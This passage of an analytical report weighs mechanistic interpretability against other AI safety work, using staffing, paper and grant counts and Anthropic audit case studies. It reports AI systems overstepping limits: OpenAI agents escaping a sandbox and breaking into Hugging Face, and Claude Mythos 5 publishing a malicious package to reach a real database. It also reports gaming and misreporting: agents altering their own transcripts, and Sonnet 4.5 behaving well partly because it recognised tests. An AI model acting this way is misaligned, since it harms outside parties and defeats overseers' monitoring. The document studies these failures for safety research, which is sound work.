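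He therefore treats interpretability as one layer of defence. Even a weak method adds something if it catches cases that the others miss. Suppose that each layer misses 20% of dangerous behaviour. If the layers fail independently, five of them together miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, which would be better than the 99.9% reliability that Nanda tentatively suggests as a standard. But if 2% of dangerous behaviour can evade every layer, the system will miss at least that much however many layers a company adds. The value of interpretability in such a system depends on how often it misses the same behaviour that behavioural tests miss, and researchers have hardly measured this.

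Nanda's argument is a convincing reason to keep working on interpretability, but it doesn't establish how much effort the field deserves, since the same reasoning would justify some effort on almost any method with independent errors. Nanda himself didn't put interpretability first. He thought reading a model's chain of thought would probably be an easier way to make progress on the first very powerful systems. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes as simple and boring but effective.

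One reader who works on controlling untrustworthy AI thought that even this gave interpretability too much credit. After finding a deceptive model, a company may also have to convince other people that it is deceptive, or find a way to use it safely, and it's less clear that reading the model's internals would help with either. Another reader defended interpretability by arguing that companies train commercial models heavily to sound friendly. That training puts less pressure on a model's internal activity than on its answers, so questioning a model might work well in a laboratory experiment but fail on a commercial product. AuditBench partly tests this argument. On its models with the most training against confessing, tools that read internals did worse than ordinary chat.

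### Whether incentives explain the field's popularity

Some critics think people work on interpretability for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post by the pseudonymous writer plex, compares interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, but scientists could tell themselves they were part of a great scientific endeavour. Plex suspects that companies likewise welcome interpretability because it helps them build better products, while the researchers believe they are making AI safe.

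A common complaint, which Potts tries to answer, is that interpretability hasn't clearly helped companies make models more capable, which weakens this explanation. More ordinary incentives are more plausible. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic work appeals to mathematically inclined people who like tidy explanations, and that the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers has too much influence on how much attention it gets. Segerie admits that he was drawn to it because he wanted to use his mathematical background.

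Segerie also reported that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training course, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, a group that supports new safety researchers, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures show that beginners liked the subject, but not that they stayed in it. Someone who had run the most recent ARENA course replied that its projects were meant to teach engineering and didn't have to be about safety.

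The strongest reply to the incentives argument is that working on easier problems is often better. One of Segerie's readers pointed out that researchers can't be reassigned to just any task. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has established methods, and suits people trained in machine learning, many of whom would do poor work on the vaguer conceptual problems of AI safety. Ngo added that people choose interpretability mainly because they don't see equally promising alternatives, and that critics would achieve more by making a proper case for such alternatives.

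This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 100 units and one person has a 1% chance of solving it in a year. Solving an easier problem is worth 20 units, and the chance is 10%. The expected values are 1 and 2, so the person should choose the easier problem. But a problem may be tractable only in the sense that work on it reliably produces papers. If only a quarter of the apparent solutions to the easier problem improve safety, its expected value falls to 0.5. Google DeepMind's 2024 work on improving SAE reconstruction had this weakness.

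Incentives also don't show that interpretability displaces other safety work, because that depends on what people would otherwise have done. Segerie puts interpretability early in his own courses to attract students' interest. This probably brings some students into safety work who would otherwise have taken ordinary jobs in AI, and draws others away from testing or policy. Segerie also describes applicants who competed hard for interpretability places at MATS, a mentoring programme, and lost motivation when they failed to get one. Some of them might have found a place in a less crowded area. He later reported that ARENA, MATS and another course had broadened what they teach, so researchers could compare what participants did before and after the change.

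### The survey's warning about opportunity cost

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, although many of its authors work in the field. They argue that too much investment could divert resources from measures that protect people sooner, such as safety training and behavioural safeguards. They also warn against waiting to release a system until it is completely understood, because complete understanding might be impossible and waiting for it would delay useful products. Such a delay would mainly harm users and would not necessarily come at the expense of other safety work.

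The survey gives little evidence that any of this has happened. Its example of opportunity cost is hypothetical, and the discussion includes no figures for staff or budgets. Processor time is the only resource measured, and one kind of tool uses thousands of hours of it. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an NLA, 4,000 hours would cost $10,000, probably less than a leading company pays one researcher for a month. Applying the tool to the largest models would cost far more, but people are probably scarcer than processor time at present. Even a large bill would not show that the money would otherwise have gone to safeguards.

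Barez and colleagues rate opportunity cost as a long-term risk, even though organisations are dividing their budgets now. The rating makes more sense given their suggestion elsewhere in the survey that mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because it can find failures that behavioural tests miss. Later, better training might prevent many of those failures, making heavy spending on interpretability harder to justify.

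Potts expects nearly the opposite, that interpretability will become more necessary as people use AI for more important tasks and behavioural tests begin to fail. If Potts is right, funders should build up the field before they need it, but if training improves as Barez and colleagues think it might, funders should be ready to spend less. Neither forecast has much evidence behind it, so funders have good reason to avoid increases or cuts that would be hard to reverse.

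If investors estimated the marginal improvement in safety before making large investments, as requested in the survey, they would at least have to name the alternative. Safety teams already make such judgements informally. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it expected the same resources to improve safety more if they went towards another of its goals. This is a documented case of one planned project being delayed in favour of other work. Critics of interpretability have yet to produce a similar case in which a safeguard or a test was delayed.

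## Anthropic's interpretability team: from long-term science to present safety work

Anthropic has spent more than most companies on interpretability, and over the past year it has redirected much of that work towards problems with its current models. In 2025 its researchers helped to audit a model that behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised that they were tests. The audit is good evidence that altering a model's internal activity can reveal something that ordinary tests miss. In 2026 the researchers helped to investigate models that had attacked real computer systems, but most of the useful evidence came from what the models wrote and did. Nearly all of the evidence from both cases comes from Anthropic, which is assessing its own programme.

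### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, the model works for a company and learns that a scan will soon uncover its own misconduct, but it can delete the files without leaving a record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 acted harmfully in none of the 100 honeypots, while an earlier model, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%.

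This large apparent improvement may overstate Sonnet 4.5's progress, because the model wrote in more than 80% of the honeypots that the situation seemed to be a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. The honeypots also closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which may have improved the score.

To look for signs of this suspicion inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become much more active on the safety tests, as had one that responds to writing about AI safety. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about being tested could not have activated them.

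A second method used only the scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

The formula exaggerates whatever has changed between the two models. For example, if a word scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one, and α is 1, its amplified score is 5. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests more often and earlier, including some that the ordinary version had not identified as tests. This suggested that the ordinary version might suspect a test without mentioning it. The method doesn't examine internal activity, so the SAE was not the only source of this idea.

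### Making and applying a steering vector

To find out whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress it with steering vectors. They made some of these vectors from pairs of short texts. One text stated that the AI assistant was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. If h₁ and h₂ are the model's activations at the last token of each text, the steering vector is

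v = h₁ − h₂

Most of what the texts have in common, such as their language and subject, cancels out. What remains should mainly represent the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation. The researchers then gave the model a honeypot and, at every token, replaced its activations h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only three activations per token. If the first text gives (2, 5, 1) and the second gives (2, 1, 2), the steering vector is (0, 4, −1). If the activations during a honeypot are (3, 6, 0) and α is 0.5, they become (3, 4, 0.5), and the later layers continue from those numbers. The model itself needs no retraining.

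The researchers tried four vectors made from pairs of texts and ten SAE features related to tests or fiction. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, because weak steering had no effect and strong steering produced nonsense. They excluded the nonsense from the results. As a control, they suppressed ten random SAE features.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, with steering | Harmful actions, Sonnet 4 |
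|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Some also led it to take harmful actions, while the random features never did. General damage from steering therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

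The 8% figure is roughly the highest result from 14 vectors, most of which gave between 0% and 5%, and the honeypots were designed to tempt the model. It therefore shouldn't be treated as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without first discussing whether it should, which is unusual for Claude. If the model had learned to associate tests with ethical behaviour, a vector might have suppressed some of its ethical reasoning along with its suspicion of being tested, and steering with random features doesn't control for that.

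The results do support the narrower conclusion that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The same steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model, in some cases raising its rate of harmful actions above Sonnet 4's. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. The blogger Zvi reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model had also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested.

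A simple method was enough because the researchers only needed to know whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. To find out, they needed a way to weaken the recognition and something to compare the result with. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test, which Anthropic acknowledges it still doesn't understand.

The obvious behavioural alternative is to write more realistic tests, and Anthropic did filter out unrealistic scenarios in another part of the audit. But realistic tests take work to write, and they don't show how much suspicion distorted the results of the existing ones. Steering does address that question, though nobody knew in advance how much distortion it should find. Hua, a researcher at MATS, has worked on this problem by training models to act differently when tested, so that researchers know what successful steering should reveal.

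### The December 2026 priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the previous year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misbehaviour not mentioned in their written output, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

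Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to investigate the causes and explain them publicly. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect future models' behaviour.

The team still does basic research. For example, its Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. It calculates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect later results, and averages this over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a version that groups similar activity together and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results. This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps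 in a model's reasoning, which could help both basic research and monitoring.

The team's change of direction has moved effort from long-term interpretability research to present safety work, the opposite of the trade-off that critics of interpretability usually describe. As a result, the scan of a model's mind that Amodei hoped for in his 2025 essay may arrive later. If Leo Gao is right that only deep understanding will carry over to future systems, developers could lack that understanding when they need it most.

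### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Reading a model's chain of thought is a cheap alternative to studying its internals. Another language model can do it, and people can check the result. The two methods are substitutes, because the better one works, the less the other can add. If monitoring the chain of thought catches a share c of harmful actions, and a tool that reads internals catches a share w of those it misses, the tool adds

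(1 − c) × w

Suppose w is 30%. If c is 90%, the tool catches another 3% of harmful actions. If c falls to 60% and w stays the same, the tool catches another 12%, which makes it four times as valuable.

Some evidence suggests that c is falling. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that these models conceal harmful plans, but a model that can solve harder problems silently has less need to write down anything a monitor could notice.

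Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. If training penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them but still take just as many. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model had improved.

This risk is as much a reason to protect the chain of thought as to replace it. A rule against penalising models for what they write in their reasoning would take far less work than developing a new way to read their internals, although it can't stop models from learning to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Interpretability may be most useful for checking whether reading the chain of thought still works.

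In July 2026, in one of the year's most serious incidents, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had an inexpensive way to detect this, a chain-of-thought monitor, but was not running it. The blogger Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

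The outside investigation also relied on written evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report. METR could not question the main model involved. Some agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small alterations. Henry thinks this shows the need to read models' internals. The alterations do show that written records can be unreliable, but the quickest improvement would have been to switch on the existing monitor.

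### Investigating an attack on real systems

Anthropic used interpretability when it investigated its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines how Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a piece of secret data in a simulated network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

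Mythos 5 found the connection early on. It planned to reach its target through PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. After trying many email providers, it opened an account and published a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies checking it for threats. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

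In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, reporting in July that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs.

Several behavioural tests contributed to the change of view. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding events. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation made it interpret them differently.

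The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in close to zero by the time it published the package. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

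Finally, they edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger evidence of a real internet, just before the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of cases, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of cases.

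Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. The behavioural evidence supports both conclusions even without interpretability.

### What the internals added

The behavioural tests could not settle whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own written claim that the internet was a simulation, so the investigators used two interpretability tools. One, the template lens, measures how closely the model's activity resembles its average activity just before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages.

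The other tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's output indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested that. At one point, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one.

These results are intriguing, but NLAs sometimes invent details. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA would produce the same signal if the environment really were simulated. The NLA also found signs that the model was making excuses in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions. But those answers argued that the environment was simulated, so the NLA may just have been describing the text.

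Anthropic calls the interpretability results "inconclusive on their own" and says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The internal evidence made one explanation somewhat more plausible but did not establish what the model believed. The private-note test supported the same explanation and was easier to understand.

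The investigators also don't seem to have found the underlying cause through interpretability. They examined training data and earlier models but could not identify a single source of the biased reasoning, though they found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. The immediate cause was a failure of operational security, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites alongside the models' behaviour. According to the later report, the attacks would probably not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Checking for such isolation is ordinary reliability engineering, but there is no sign that Anthropic neglected it because of its interpretability research.

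A second investigation concerned tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately provided internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. Interpretability might be better placed to answer that question.

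Newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in its September investigation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulations of the PyPI attack, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Steering them against this belief, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, could help show how they would act if they thought the systems were real.

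### Release decisions and misuse classifiers

Anthropic now uses interpretability in some of its pre-release checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how NLAs helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by revealing cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. Such cases would have been hard to find by reading only the model's answers, and they matter mainly because they affect how far anyone should trust the other test results.

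It is less clear how much such findings influence whether or how a company releases a model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, which it chose after testing the model's dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The steering experiment was part of a separate assessment of how the model tends to behave. It gave Anthropic a reason to trust a perfect score less, but also some reassurance, since the steered model still did no worse than Sonnet 4.

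Misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests or actions, are a more direct safeguard. The probes in Gemini show that such classifiers can use a model's internal activity with very little computation. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity classifiers for the exercises, so in the September investigation it tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the attacks.

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
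|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have caught two, but missed Mythos 5 |

The chain-of-thought monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's misleading reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This weakness is different from the one that concerns Lindsey, since the model had written out plenty of reasoning. A monitor that read internal activity might have been harder to mislead, given the NLA's 44 signals that the environment was real. But the cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped the attack anyway, and these results don't show that adding an NLA would have improved on them.

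The compute required also limits what a tool like an NLA can do. To look for other incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each position it describes. If each flagged transcript contained 10,000 tokens, an NLA would have had to generate 46 trillion tokens to cover them all, 500 times as many as Claude would have had to read. Probes use little enough compute for work on this scale, but they help only when researchers already know what they are looking for. For now, an NLA is better suited to close study of a few suspicious transcripts.

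### Anthropic's assessment of its own work

Anthropic trains the models, develops the interpretability tools, and decides which results to publish. It also hopes to gain commercially from interpretability. The system card's conclusion that studying a model's internals has "a productive role" in audits before release comes from the company that paid for the work, and Lindsey was explaining his own team's priorities. Neither Anthropic nor Lindsey had much reason to ask whether the same researchers could have achieved more by writing realistic tests or checking network settings.

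Anthropic has nevertheless published results unfavourable to its programme. It described the interpretability evidence from the Mythos 5 attack as weak and admitted that its earlier account of the incidents had been too confident. It also released the full transcript of the attack so that others could analyse it.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its transcripts and employees. This access should allow METR to check the behavioural findings. To also check the interpretability results, METR would need to run the interpretability tools on Mythos 5, including on transcripts where the environment really was simulated.

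## Where the field's researchers, papers and money go

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved interpretability researchers towards more immediate safety work, but their decisions don't show what is happening across the field. Several groups have counted the field's staff, papers and grants. By their figures, interpretability is one of the largest areas of published safety research, and other safety research has grown alongside it. Money is harder to trace because public records omit most of what companies spend on their own researchers. Nobody seems to have measured what interpretability researchers would otherwise have worked on.

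### Estimates of staff

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) roughly estimates how many full-time staff work in each of many safety research programmes. Its reviewers sorted a year of alignment papers and forum posts into these programmes. They call the review shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them.

| Research programme | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
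|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Extracting knowledge a model doesn't state | 20–40 | 9 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 | 11 |
| Comparing a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| Matching a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 | 3 |
| Safeguards such as classifiers and monitors | 100 or more | 6 |
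| Monitoring the chain of thought | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control: getting safe work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |

Arb Research classes the first six programmes as interpretability. Their ranges add up to between 200 and 450 people, compared with at least 115 for the last three. Both totals count some people more than once. Leo Gao, for example, appears under reverse engineering, sparse autoencoders and chain-of-thought monitoring. Some lie detectors use only a model's answers, so not everyone in that row studies the model's internals.

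Interpretability is not the largest area. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models, mostly during training, so that they behave as intended. Interpretability's share of the field depends heavily on whether this counts as safety work or ordinary product development, which is debatable.

The review also suggests that companies could expand their safety teams. Arb Research estimates that these teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large AI companies it covers, so a company could add an interpretability researcher by moving someone from outside safety rather than from its testing team. But managers may give safety a fixed number of posts, in which case adding an interpretability researcher would leave one fewer post for other safety work because of a limit the company itself set.

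### What the paper counts include

Papers are easier to count than people, but counting them may exaggerate interpretability's size. Arb Research's review lists 6 outputs for safeguards, which have at least 100 staff, and 44 for sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method with at most 100 staff. The lists are selective, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference this large suggests that people who build safeguards publish much less than people who work on sparse autoencoders.

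Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give one reason for this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Companies can publish mechanistic interpretability research without much risk, whereas some robustness research could help attackers. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the one category that fitted it best.

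Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, or 24%. It came second to research on improving the human feedback that companies use in training, which had 31. Robustness had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. Only one paper was about deliberately creating misbehaving models to study them, and none were about control.

The totals are small enough that a few missing papers could noticeably change each category's share. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reported in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024) that the data missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability work. If that hypothetically meant five papers, adding them would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28%. A specialist in robustness might find similar gaps in that category.

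Broader counts differ widely because they define safety differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, trained a model to recognise safety articles under a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The annual number more than quadrupled over that period. ETO's newer *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, attributes 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, to authors at American organisations. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO doesn't break either total down by topic.

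*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found a much higher proportion of safety work, classing 1,178 of 9,439 papers (about 12%) as safety and reliability research. But it covered only generative AI papers from five leading companies and six leading American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025.

The definition of interpretability matters as much. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 clusters of research on trustworthy AI, containing 29,858 articles from five years. Explainability was a prominent topic in these clusters, along with privacy and robustness. Delaney and colleagues counted only mechanistic work as interpretability, so anyone who also included explainability papers like these would find far more of it than they did.

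Categories also change over time. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It had no separate category for evaluation or monitoring. Comparing its results with a recent count could therefore make interpretability's share seem to have fallen merely because nobody had counted the newer areas before.

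### Why shares mislead

Even with a perfect count of researchers, each area's share would not be enough to show whether interpretability had displaced other work. Suppose a field starts with 30 researchers in interpretability and 70 in other areas. The table shows three ways the field might develop. Its last two columns depend on how many researchers the other areas would have had if interpretability had stayed at 30.

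| | Interpretability | Other areas | Interpretability's share | Other areas if interpretability had not grown | Researchers displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | 30% | – | – |
| Growth from new people only | 80 | 120 | 40% | 120 | 0 |
| Growth partly from other areas | 80 | 120 | 40% | 150 | 30 |
| Slow growth | 40 | 160 | 20% | 170 | 10 |

In the second and third rows, interpretability's share rises from 30% to 40%, even though the other areas gain 50 researchers. The visible numbers are the same in both rows, but 30 of interpretability's new researchers in one row, and none in the other, would otherwise have worked in another area of safety. In the last row, interpretability's share falls, even though all ten of its new researchers would otherwise have worked on something else in safety.

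Actual counts most resemble the last row, at least in the observable columns. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data project with figures up to June 2026, searched preprints for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" and found 69 matching papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. A separate search for safety papers of all kinds found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025.

Interpretability research grew about 9.5-fold, while all safety research grew nearly 11-fold. The two searches used different terms, so the safety total may be missing some interpretability papers. But even if it included all of them, the number of other safety papers would still have risen from 282 to 3,156. So if interpretability displaced other safety work, it only slowed that work's growth.

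Interpretability papers equalled about 20% of the safety total in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. *Whose Safety?* reported much higher shares, but they also fell between 2020 and 2025. Neither result suggests interpretability has been taking over the field. Both are weaker evidence about where researchers go, because authors may start using a term such as "mechanistic interpretability" for work they were already doing.

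### Grants and government programmes

*A genealogy of AI safety* lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million, of which $1.04 million went specifically to interpretability and about $96.7 million to evaluations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that funders gave evaluations more than 90 times as much as interpretability. This seems to be the opposite of what critics of interpretability claim.

That ratio is far too high. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1.04 million would pay five people for one year, but Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks alone. Most of these researchers' pay must come from company budgets, universities and grants that don't specify a topic. Anthropic's interpretability team, for instance, does not appear in a list of grants.

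The evaluation figure, by contrast, may be too high. About $66 million of it comes from the stated budgets of three public bodies, in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The project's author counts these budgets as evaluation funding, but the bodies can also do other work, and their spending may differ from their stated budgets.

The list also seems to leave out some spending on evaluation. It includes one evaluation grant of $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest private funder. But *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks. With gaps this large, the grant data can't show which area gets more money overall.

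The grant records are somewhat better evidence that total funding has grown. Recorded grants rose from about $128 million in 2014–2019 to about $335 million between 2024 and mid-2026. Part of the increase is due to more thorough searching of recent years, but new government institutes have clearly added money that philanthropists did not provide.

One large funding call shows that a budget can be flexible. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* covered 21 research areas in five categories, including model transparency and adversarial machine learning, which includes jailbreaks and control.

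Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough, so a strong interpretability proposal did not have to displace a strong testing proposal. This is better evidence against crowding out than any figure for interpretability's share of papers, though it covers only one funder and one call. Money spent in 2025 also cannot fund later projects, so the trade-off may come in a later year.

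Government programmes often combine the areas that critics want to compare. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 groups interpretability with control and robustness. If an agency funds all three from one budget, its total spending won't show how much went to each. To show that balance, the agency would have to publish the topic of each project, including those it rejected.

### Venture capital and the supply of researchers

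Investors have also put money into interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in one funding round, nearly 50 times the recorded grants for the subject. They have also put a total of $218.5 million into four companies that mainly protect AI systems from attack.

Most of this is probably new money for safety. Venture investors expect a return, and few of them would otherwise have donated to a non-profit that tests models. Without Goodfire, its investors would more likely have bought shares in another technology company.

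New money can still displace other work if there are too few qualified people. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills. If a company uses its investors' money to hire someone who would otherwise have tested models for a non-profit, testing loses a researcher even though no donor has moved any funding. If the company instead hires someone from an advertising firm and trains them, safety research gains a researcher. Analysts could distinguish these cases using employees' career histories, but not using funding data.

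### What specialists would fund next

Counts of researchers, papers and money show where effort goes, but not where more of it would do the most good. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5.

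O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas by multiplying their average ratings on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking included only areas that had at least three raters on both statements.

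| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Progress from $10 million (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
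| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 27 | Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| 50 | How internal structure develops in training | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) |
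| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| 55 | Foundations of interpretability | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| 65 | Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) |

Evaluation and monitoring did best, which supports the critics who want additional funding to go there. Of the 31 participants who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities, mostly through evaluation, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent, but they did not blame interpretability for it.

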